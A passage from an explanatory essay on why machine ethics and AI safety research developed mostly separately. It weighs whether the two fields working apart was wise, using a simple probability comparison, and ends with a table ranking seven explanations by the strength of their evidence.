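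Some joint authorship is also easy to overlook. Adrian Weller was on the 2017 panel on value learning with Russell, Rossi and Conitzer. He later joined Cave, Nyrup and one other co-author in surveying the reasons for and against building ethical machines, and the risks of doing so.

The contrary view is right that there was continuity in the questions and, to a lesser extent, in the people. This does not show lasting collaboration, because researchers can take up a question without working with anyone who asked it before. The ETHICS dataset, for example, was developed in this way.

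### Was separate work the better choice?

Vallor, who wanted more cooperation, accepted that the two research agendas could continue independently, as they always had. The agendas had the same ultimate goal and need not conflict if there was enough money and talent for both, though she admitted there seldom was. The Hastings report recommended funding as many approaches as possible because nobody knew which would succeed. Working separately also spares specialists from having to explain themselves to each other, which had taken up much of the first workshop.

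The argument turns on whether the two fields were rivals for the same solution or were each working on half of it. Suppose each has a 20% chance of success, independent of the other. If either could solve the whole problem alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%,

and merging them might waste a chance. If safety requires both halves, the chance that both succeed is only

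0.2 × 0.2 = 4%,

and somebody still has to fit the halves together.

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Wallach for the Future of Life Institute, made the case for preference learning as a complete solution. A machine that learned from people's behaviour, conversations, books and films would also learn their moral theories, because those are among the things people care about. Wallach did not object to this as a description of the final goal, but he thought such a machine would first have to understand what a norm is and when it applies, and machine ethicists had been working on those simpler problems for years.

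The division of labour made sense for some research. Russell's group could prove theorems about off switches without help from moral philosophers, and Winfield could test an ethical filter on a robot without a theory of superintelligence. It worked badly where one field's assumptions affected the other's results, as with the IEEE committees' conflicting views on testing before release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count a clean division of labour as a form of compartmentalised coexistence because both fields can neglect the problems they share. There is no way to know whether joint research would have produced safer systems, but specialists who divide up a problem normally exchange their results, and these two fields mostly did not.

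### How well supported each explanation is

This ranking is a judgment based on a handful of cases, and several of the causes probably reinforced each other.

| Rank | Explanation | What the evidence establishes | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement on wording without a shared research problem | Broad principles, separate chapters, no joint project from the workshops | That a defined and testable problem made the difference in 2024 |
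| 2 | Disagreement about AGI | Two of the three tensions at the workshops; the limits on the 2018 grants | That it stopped people from working together on simple systems |
| 3 | Different methods | Late use of reinforcement learning in machine ethics; little shared code or testing | That these gaps deterred safety researchers |
| 4 | Short funding | No renewals for the 2015 machine ethics projects or the workshops | That longer grants would have led to joint research |
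| 5 | The pull of bias and transparency | Rapid growth, mostly after 2021; some changes of direction | That it cost the two fields a shared venue |
| 6 | University incentives | The organisers' complaint; little ethics in leading AI venues | That they kept younger researchers away |
| 7 | The turn to governance | Wallach's congress and later work | That it displaced any technical collaboration |

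If the Future of Life Institute's unpublished grant applications include a rejected joint proposal from a machine ethicist and a safety researcher, funding should rank much higher among these explanations. Such a proposal would show that at least one pair had found a shared problem and lacked only the money to work on it.
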